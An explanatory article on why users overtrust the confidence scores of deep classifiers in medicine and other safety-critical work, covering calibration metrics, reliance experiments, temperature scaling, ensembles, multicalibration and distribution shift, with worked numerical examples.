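# Why users overtrust the uncertainty estimates of deep classifiers in safety-critical work, and what would reduce it

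## What does a classifier's stated uncertainty mean, and when do users trust it too much?

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts an input, such as a photograph, a scan or a recording, into one of a fixed set of classes. In medicine, aviation, policing and other safety-critical work, a person often makes the final decision and treats the classifier's answer as advice. The advice may come with a confidence score, as in "pneumonia, 95%". An uncertainty estimate is any output meant to tell a user how likely the classifier is to be wrong, and the confidence score is the most familiar kind.

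*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated health care, where a human doctor should take over whenever a diagnostic network's confidence score is low. A doctor who works this way spends less time on cases with high scores, so errors in those cases are the ones the doctor is most likely to miss. The safety of this arrangement depends on how closely the scores match the classifier's actual accuracy, and on what people do when the two differ.

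### From a scan to a percentage

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, for each class. Suppose a network for chest scans has three classes, and a particular scan gives pneumonia a raw score of 4, healthy 1 and tumour 0. A function called softmax turns these into shares of one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

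$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so pneumonia gets a 93.6% share, healthy 4.7% and tumour 1.7%. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest share, and the confidence score is that share.

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do, but that does not make them the probability that the classifier is right. One reason, according to Rudner and Toner (2024) in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that training optimises for accurate answers, so an answer scored at 99.9% need not be right more often than one scored at 95%. They add in a note that the usual training loss does, to some extent, discourage a network from being confident and wrong on its training examples. Guo and colleagues add that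 in theory the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the outputs match the true class probabilities. With a finite training set, though, a large network can keep lowering its loss by raising its confidence on examples it already classifies correctly.

The other reason is that softmax must distribute the full 100% among the classes on the list. Rudner and Toner imagine a model that reads handwritten zip codes being given a page with a bug splattered across it. The model has no "none of the above" option, so some digit gets the highest score. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the top class the same 93.6% as scores of 4, 1 and 0. A scan that offers little evidence for any class can therefore get the same confidence as a textbook case.

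### Calibration and discrimination

Since the score carries no built-in meaning, someone has to check it against results. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: out of 100 predictions made at 80%, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

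where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. No finite test can establish this for every possible value of $p$, so evaluators approximate. They take cases with known answers, sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and compute the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts the points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so an alarming gap may rest on a handful of them.

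Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans. On 800 of them, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. On the other 200, average confidence is 95% but accuracy is only 80%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3%. That is low, but all of the calibration error comes from the answers a busy reader is most likely to accept without checking. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest looking at the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which here is 15 percentage points.

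In this common form, both measures cover only the score of the chosen answer. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, note that a classifier can do well on them while the smaller percentages it gives the other answers are wrong. Those percentages may matter more in a clinic. Rudner and Toner observe that a doctor would probably act differently on a 0.1% chance of disease than on a 30% chance, although a classifier would label neither scan as diseased.

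Discrimination is a separate property: how well an uncertainty estimate ranks wrong answers below right ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. (Medical statisticians use the same word and the same measure for a neighbouring question, whether a model ranks patients who have a disease above patients who do not.)

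A classifier can be well calibrated without its scores separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 scans right and attaches 80% to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't be used to pick out the 20 scans that need rechecking. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each class, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for prediction. If a classifier instead attaches 99% to its 80 right answers and 97% to its 20 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, and rechecking everything below 98% would catch every error. But its scores are badly calibrated, because every answer marked 97% is wrong, and a reader who took that figure literally would accept all 20.

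This also happens in real models. In tests of language models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low and sometimes close to zero. Calibration is easier to repair afterwards than separation. A correction that only stretches or squeezes the probability scale keeps the cases in the same order, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that it cannot improve how well a model separates the classes. In its comparison of classifiers, two older methods, logistic regression and support vector machines, gave well-calibrated probabilities but ranked 15th to 17th on separation.

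Developers do not always publish measures of both discrimination and calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of discrimination and only 36% with a measure of calibration. A buyer cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.95, which measures discrimination, whether the model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

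### Noisy data and limited knowledge

A confidence score of 60% can arise in two different situations. In the first, the input itself is ambiguous because the sensor was noisy, the test is unreliable, or experts disagree about how to label the same image. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is slightly different and further readings are just as noisy. More training data of the same kind will not reduce this uncertainty, but a better instrument might. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of switching to a more reliable clinical test.

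In the other situation, the model has seen too little data to be sure of the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data does reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro imagines a network trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It works tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, and training it on more cat pictures would fix this. Medical datasets can have a similar gap. Breast cancer is more common in older patients, so a dataset may contain few young ones. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a diagnostic model trained on such a dataset may make more errors for young patients.

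The distinction matters to users because an ordinary softmax score mainly reflects the first kind. According to Bhatt and colleagues, few standard methods express the second kind at all. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) drew 1,000 resampled versions of a heart disease dataset, trained a simple model on each, and compared the models' risk estimates for two patients. The average risks were not far apart, at 55% and 65%. But the standard deviation across models was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other, whose estimate therefore depended much more on which records happened to be in the training data. Users who see only one percentage per patient can't see that difference, which matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where relevant training data is scarcest.

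### Two hospitals with the same display

Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier, and each collects 200 scans for which it displayed "95% sure". At hospital A, 190 of the answers are right. At hospital B, where the patients or scanners differ from those in the training data, 160 are right. A clinician who accepts all of these answers makes 10 errors at A and 40 at B, although the classifier displays the same confidence at both.

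Whether she should follow the classifier depends on how accurate she is without it. If she would get 90% of these scans right on her own, she would make 20 errors in 200. Following the classifier would then halve her errors at A and double them at B. She can't tell from the screen whether the classifier is performing as it does at A or as it does at B. To find out, she would need a count of its right and wrong answers at her own site.

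The example helps to separate three errors that people tend to run together under the heading of trusting AI too much.

At hospital A, the reader trusts a wrong answer on 10 scans. The score there is accurate, because it implied that about one answer in twenty would be wrong, and one in twenty was. If the reader had no other information about those 10 scans, it was reasonable for her to accept the classifier's answers, even though they were wrong.

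The user at hospital B makes the error of trusting a wrong confidence score. She believes the classifier is right 95% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. This false belief will distort every decision she bases on its labels, including those that turn out well.

Users at hospital A can make the subtler mistake of reading a correct score as a guarantee about one case. Suppose 150 of the 200 scans there are routine and the classifier gets them all right, while the other 50 come from patients with earlier lung surgery and it gets 40 right. The total is still 190 of 200, so the label is perfectly calibrated, but accuracy for patients with earlier surgery is only 80%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a more extreme example. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, and 60% of them do have cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has it and only 20% of another.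 They call this error grouping loss, and they detected it in widely used vision and language networks, especially on data that differed from the training data. They also found that published papers often describe a calibrated score as if it were the true probability for the individual, so we can hardly expect a nurse or a police officer to avoid the same mistake.

Statistical corrections can't fully remove the problem, because guarantees for a single individual are impossible in general. Kompa and colleagues compare the difference between average and individual guarantees to the difference between telling a cancer patient the average five-year survival rate for the disease and giving a rate predicted from that patient's own clinical features. The average is true and useful, but a patient may still want to know how typical their own case is.

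### Overtrust, overreliance and underreliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Research on automation distinguished the two long before deep learning. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) described "misuse" (relying on a machine inappropriately) and "disuse" (rejecting what it can do) as two forms of inappropriate reliance. Here, overtrust means believing that a classifier or its uncertainty estimate is more dependable than it is. Overreliance means following the classifier when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right and the user is wrong.

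Trust (an attitude) and reliance (a behaviour) often go together, but not always. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, trust mostly by questionnaire and reliance by what people do. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) measures trust in the AI's accuracy separately from trust in its confidence score, which is the distinction needed for hospital B.

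To measure reliance, most experimenters ask for an answer twice. The participant looks at a case and decides, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI has followed it or simply held the same opinion all along. Four outcomes are informative:

| User's first answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Outcome |
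|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows where the user switched to the right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows where the user kept the right answer. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

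They tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the experimenters chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on only half. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, relative AI reliance was 29.59%, meaning that they ignored the AI about 70% of the time when it could have corrected them. Their relative self-reliance was 71.87%, meaning that they gave in about 28% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Underreliance was much more common than overreliance in this experiment, though people had good reason to resist an AI that was wrong half the time. In a second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI's answer, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87%, while relative self-reliance barely changed, at 69.45%. The added agreement was mostly with right answers,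 which a simple count of how often people agreed with the AI would not have shown.

The method leaves out every case where the user's first answer matches the AI's because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred from those cases. Yet a radiologist who leans towards "benign", sees "benign, 95%" and stops looking may have relied heavily on the classifier. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour, since it makes people think before they see the advice, which they may not do on a busy ward.

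Some researchers instead report the switch fraction, which is how often users who disagreed at first change to the AI's answer. For numerical answers, some use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves toward the AI's estimate as a share of the initial gap between the two estimates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for classifying the results. If a user starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, the oldest scheme counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme excludes the case. Overreliance rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. They also provide little evidence yet about professionals, because 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

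Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to scoring people case by case. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they argue that the usual definition lacks a statistical grounding and conflates forming a correct belief about how likely the AI is to be right with deciding well whether to follow it on a particular case. Such a definition can fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one, as the two hospitals show. Suppose the scans pose a yes-or-no question and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. At hospital A the two would disagree on 28 of the 200 scans, with the classifier right on 19 and the reader on 9. At hospital B they would disagree on 52, with the classifier right on 16 and the reader on 36. A reader who always follows the classifier has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0% at both hospitals,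 although her policy is the better one at A and a bad one at B.

Guo and colleagues propose measuring reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when the two disagree, and comparing it with the probability for an ideally rational person who has the same information. If the reader has only the label to go on, that ideal probability is 100% at hospital A and 0% at hospital B. Their framework then divides the loss from bad decisions into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the part caused by following it on the wrong cases. Better information about accuracy might reduce the first part, and clearer displays or more careful thought might reduce the second. To use the framework, the experimenter must know how accurate the person and the AI each are on the cases in question, which many studies do not report. Counting the cases in which people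 followed wrong advice is still a fair measure of the harm that advice did. To show that users were mistaken to follow it, a study must also show that they would have done better by relying on themselves.

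## Why can stated confidence be wrong on familiar data?

At hospital B the displayed 95% was wrong because the patients or scanners differed from those in the training data. A score can also be wrong on new scans from the same machines and the same kinds of patients as in training. Developers can find much of this error before a classifier goes into use because they already have this kind of data to test it on.

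### How training pushes confidence up

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. For each training example, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss is 0.105 when *p* is 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Because it never reaches zero, a network that already classifies an example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

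Scaling up all the raw scores raises the confidence without changing the answer. The chest scan with raw scores of 4 for pneumonia, 1 for healthy and 0 for tumour had a confidence score of 93.6%. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises it to 99.7%. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss falls from 0.066 to 0.003. If the patient is healthy, it rises from 3.07 to 6.00. A large network can classify almost all of its training examples correctly, so during training the reductions in loss outweigh the increases. The network still makes mistakes on new scans, and its confidence is inflated on those too.

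In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the share of test photographs it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on those photographs.

Guo and colleagues' paper is the classic statement that deep networks are overconfident. Researchers in 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, and a small, older-style five-layer network was still fairly well calibrated on CIFAR-100, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when they were trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these changes caused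 the worse calibration.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration while training a 50-layer ResNet for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. ECE was lowest at pass 60 and then climbed, while accuracy improved only slightly. They also sorted the photographs by how confident the network had been at pass 60. With further training, confidence on the low-confidence photographs rose until it nearly matched confidence on the high-confidence ones. They saw the same rise in ECE when they trained an image transformer and fine-tuned a language model.

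Wrong labels make the problem worse. In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), networks trained with cross-entropy were already extremely confident by the time they reached their best accuracy, and their expected calibration error (ECE) grew with the amount of label noise. Medical labels often contain mistakes, so this matters for clinical classifiers.

Overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, probably doesn't fully explain why stated confidence can be wrong on familiar data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a far simpler method than a deep classifier, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

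### Newer classifiers can be underconfident

Not every current classifier overstates its confidence. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated. But they add that such models tend to lose this property during fine-tuning, when developers train them in repeated passes over a smaller dataset for a particular task. Medical classifiers are commonly built this way.

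In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image classifiers with three that they call current-generation, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and tended to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of photographs, with an expected calibration error of 9.4%. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was right on 81.8%, with an error of 3.8%. Hekler and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the newer models' design, their pretraining data or the measures their developers took against overfitting. They suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, but a doctor who rechecks every low score will spend time on answers that were right.

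The calibration ranking changed when four of the models were fine-tuned on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet, which both use convolutions (filters that pick out local patterns), were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Good calibration on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be well calibrated on medical images.

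Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) tested two networks on small pictures of clothing and found that the more accurate one was markedly overconfident and less well calibrated than the other.

### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair leaves the trained network alone and changes only the last step. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

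$$\text{softmax}(z/T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With *T* = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so confidence in pneumonia drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Dividing every score by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the classifier's answers don't change.

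To choose *T*, developers run the network on labelled cases held out of training and pick the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out scans and, for simplicity, the network gives all of them scores of 4, 1 and 0. Of these scans, 736 show pneumonia, 164 are healthy and 100 show a tumour.

| Temperature | Pneumonia | Healthy | Tumour | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
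| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 22.5% | 16.2% | 0.79 |

*T* = 2 is the best choice because the percentages then match the observed shares. Real scores vary from scan to scan, so a single temperature has to be a compromise.

Temperature scaling is often a good compromise. Guo and colleagues used it to cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. They also tried matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers, but it overfitted the held-out photographs and raised ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also works on underconfident models. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

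The correction preserves the order of the classes within each case, but with three or more classes it can change how the cases rank by confidence. A second scan with scores of 2.6, 0 and −10 starts at 93.1% confidence, just below the first scan. At *T* = 2 its confidence is 78.5%, above the first scan's 73.6%. A hospital that rechecks its lowest-confidence cases might therefore recheck different ones after the correction.

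The method also needs enough held-out cases, including some that the classifier gets wrong. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that if the classifier gets every held-out case right, cross-entropy keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so the fitted correction drives every score towards 100%. This can easily happen with a small set and an accurate classifier. One safeguard the paper mentions is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that would also block the correction an underconfident model like ConvNeXt needs.

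Small datasets are common in medicine. The breast ultrasound collection that Hekler and colleagues used has only 780 images, and images set aside to fit a temperature cannot be used for training. Temperature scaling and similar corrections worked about as well on the skin images as on everyday photographs, but they helped less on the other three medical datasets. These gains apply to data like the held-out set, and they can shrink or reverse when conditions change.

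### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence score but doesn't show how much the answer depends on the particular network. Developers can estimate this with a deep ensemble, which is several networks of the same design trained from different random starting points. They run every network on each new case and average the probabilities, and they can also record how much the networks disagree.

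Suppose five networks each estimate the probability of pneumonia from two scans. For the first scan, all five give 80%. For the second, four give 99% and one gives 4%. The average is 80% for both scans, so reporting only the average would hide the difference between them. The networks' agreement on 80% for the first scan points to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input, while their disagreement on the second points to epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce.

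Averaging can also lower the confidence score. The ensemble's top percentage is never higher than the average of its members' top percentages, and it is lower whenever they favour different answers. This helps if the networks are overconfident, but if they are already underconfident, it makes the problem worse unless accuracy also falls. Networks trained on the same records can also learn the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

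The main drawback is cost. Five networks take about five times the computing power to train and again to run on each scan.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, avoids the extra training. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same scan through the network many times. Each run switches off a different random selection of units, so the percentages vary slightly. Developers use the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

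This takes one round of training but perhaps dozens of runs per case, which could be a problem when an answer is needed quickly. The spread is only an approximation, since all the thinned-out versions come from one trained network. Ruijs and colleagues found that the method had limits in a deep network prone to overfitting. They also cite a study of a signal-processing task in which the method's uncertainty intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

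### The right average can be wrong for a patient

At hospital A, the classifier's 95% confidence was perfectly calibrated overall, but its accuracy was only 80% for patients with earlier lung surgery. Suppose another classifier displays 90% confidence for 1,000 patients, half of whom have had such surgery. If it is right for 495 of the 500 without surgery (99%) and 405 of the 500 with it (81%), its overall accuracy is exactly the 90% it displays.

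Grouping loss measures the size of this error. With squared error as the loss, it equals the variance of the true chances among cases with the same score. Here the true chance in each group differs from the average by 0.09, so the grouping loss is 0.09² = 0.0081. A calibration check on all 1,000 cases doesn't reveal the error because the two deviations cancel.

Temperature scaling can't help when both groups have the same raw scores, because it will return the same percentage for both. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) show that if a decision-maker has only the score, recalibrating it and applying the right cut-off gives the best available results for yes-or-no decisions. Any remaining loss comes from grouping people with different risks under the same score. Suppose a hospital judges a recheck worthwhile whenever the risk of error is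 above 15%. With a perfectly calibrated confidence of 90%, nobody is rechecked, although all 500 surgery patients should be, since their risk is 19%. Lowering the cut-off enough to include them would also send the other 500 for rechecks. The hospital needs the surgical history as well as the score to tell the two groups apart.

How common this is on familiar data remains uncertain. In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues detected grouping loss in vision networks, mainly on unusual images such as paintings and toys. They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is somewhat reassuring. But their method gives only a minimum estimate of the loss, and it detects groups using the network's internal representation of the image. If surgery did not affect that representation, the method would miss the two groups in the example.

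Multicalibration is a partial answer. It requires the score to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as women, patients over 70 and patients with earlier surgery. It falls between calibration over everyone and calibration for each individual, the two ends of the range of conditions that *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the original algorithm as repeatedly finding violations and correcting them. In the example, it would find that the model is right only 81% of the time for patients with earlier surgery and a score of 90%, and change their score to 81%. It would change the score to 99% for the others, and continue until no listed group had a gap larger than the chosen tolerance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that the algorithm took less computation than fine-tuning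 the whole model and was better for decisions than ordinary recalibration. It does not protect groups that nobody thought to list or that the records do not identify.

Multicalibration also needs a lot of labelled data. Checking 20 separate groups at 10 levels of confidence, with 100 cases for each combination, takes 20,000 cases. Even then, an observed accuracy of 90% for any one combination has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Theory suggests that greater precision requires many more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of cases any method needs in the hardest problems, even when the list of groups is fairly short. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) puts the minimum at roughly 1/ε^(*k*+2), where ε is the tolerated error and *k* is the number of levels in the quantity being predicted. For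 a single probability *k* is 1, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many when measuring one overall accuracy rate.

Developers usually get these cases by holding back data that could have improved the classifier, which is not always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* cites earlier experiments with isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that fits a non-decreasing step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy. On some benchmarks, models calibrated this way were better calibrated within groups than models whose developers had held back data for a separate multicalibration step.

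### Why ECE can mislead

Most of the results above rest on ECE, which ignores the direction of the error, as *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025) points out. The underconfident ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNet had an ECE of 9.4%, close to the 9.2% of the overconfident ResNet that Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100. A reliability diagram would show the difference between them.

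Wide bins tend to make calibration look better than it is, because underconfident and overconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose one bin covers all scores from 80% to 100%. It holds 100 predictions at 82%, of which 92 are right, and 100 at 98%, of which 88 are right. Average confidence and average accuracy in the bin are both 90%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 90% reveals a gap of 10 percentage points in each half, and ECE becomes 10%.

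Small samples usually have the opposite effect, making calibration look worse than it is. If a classifier whose 90% scores are exactly right is tested on 10 cases scored at 90%, it is more likely to get 8 or 10 right than exactly 9. ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so the measured gap will average about 7 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. With 1,000 cases, it will average about 0.8 points. Narrower bins reduce the first problem but worsen this one, because each bin holds fewer cases.

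An ECE from a small hospital test may therefore be too high or too low. Comparing ECEs between studies also requires care because studies can bin cases differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of cases.

Berta and colleagues avoid bins by recalibrating the model with a fitted temperature and taking the drop in loss as the calibration error. In the temperature table, the loss fell from 0.96 to 0.75, so the estimated calibration error is 0.21. This figure is harder to explain to a clinician than a gap in percentage points, and it misses any error that a single temperature can't correct.

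None of these measures helps if the labels are in doubt. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard calibration methods assume each case has one correct label. Suppose ten radiologists read each of 100 difficult scans, six of the ten see pneumonia in each scan, and the dataset records only the majority view. A classifier that answers "pneumonia, 99%" on all 100 scans will look almost perfectly calibrated, even though four of the ten radiologists would disagree with each answer.

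## What happens to uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar settings?

Developers fit temperature scaling and similar corrections to held-out cases that resemble the training data. The hospital that buys the classifier may have a different make of scanner, healthier patients, or cases of diseases absent from the training set. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. Hospital B, where answers displayed at 95% were right only 80% of the time, is an example. The type of change partly determines how much a shift distorts the confidence score and whether anyone can detect the distortion without checking answers.

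### Equipment, frequency and new kinds of input

When a clinic replaces its mammography scanner or a pathology laboratory changes how it stains tissue samples, the images look different, although the patients and their diseases are the same. If a given image still implies the same chance of disease, researchers call the change covariate shift. A human expert may barely notice the change, but a network that relies on fine texture or colour can start to make mistakes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on real changes of scanner and stain.

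Conditions can also become more or less common while each one looks the same as before, which researchers call label shift. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives the example of causes of death, which differ between hospitals and the wider community, although the symptoms of any one cause are probably similar in both.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier is right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it, and displays 90% confidence with every answer. If half the patients in the training data had pneumonia, that confidence is correct for both answers. At a screening clinic, only 100 of 1,000 people have pneumonia. The classifier finds 90 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its "pneumonia" answers are right only half the time. Its "healthy" answers are right 810 times out of 820. Overall accuracy is still 90%, so ECE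 calculated over all answers together is still zero and doesn't reveal the problem.

The input may also belong to a class that isn't on the classifier's list, such as a disease absent from the training data. Every answer the classifier can give is then wrong, so the only safe output is low confidence. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes absent from the training data. Accuracy was about 80% on the known classes, but on the mixture even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

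In real settings, several things often change at once. For example, Roschewitz and colleagues used chest X-ray data in which the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all differed.

### Why confidence can be highest far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network can become more confident as its inputs become stranger, instead of moving towards an even split among the classes. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so each raw score is a straight-line function of the input. A ReLU network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number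 of regions and applies one straight-line formula per score in each.

Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the raw score for class *k* is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

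where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed numbers for that region. Unless two classes tie, the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls steadily away from the others, and the confidence score approaches 100%. If there are two classes and the gap between them equals α, confidence is 73% when α is 1, 95% when it is 3 and 99.995% when it is 10. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. With a temperature of 2, α merely has to be twice as large to produce the same confidence.

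Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To test for a similar effect in images, they scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

Photographs from outside the training classes are a more realistic test, and confidence fell on these, but not far enough. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The theorem explains why this design does not force confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that an unfamiliar scan will usually get a higher confidence score than a familiar one.

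Hein and colleagues also trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes when given noise. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers to 26% without reducing its accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, its average confidence was still 76%. An X-ray of a disease missing from the training data also looks much like other X-rays, so training on noise may do little to lower a network's confidence on it.

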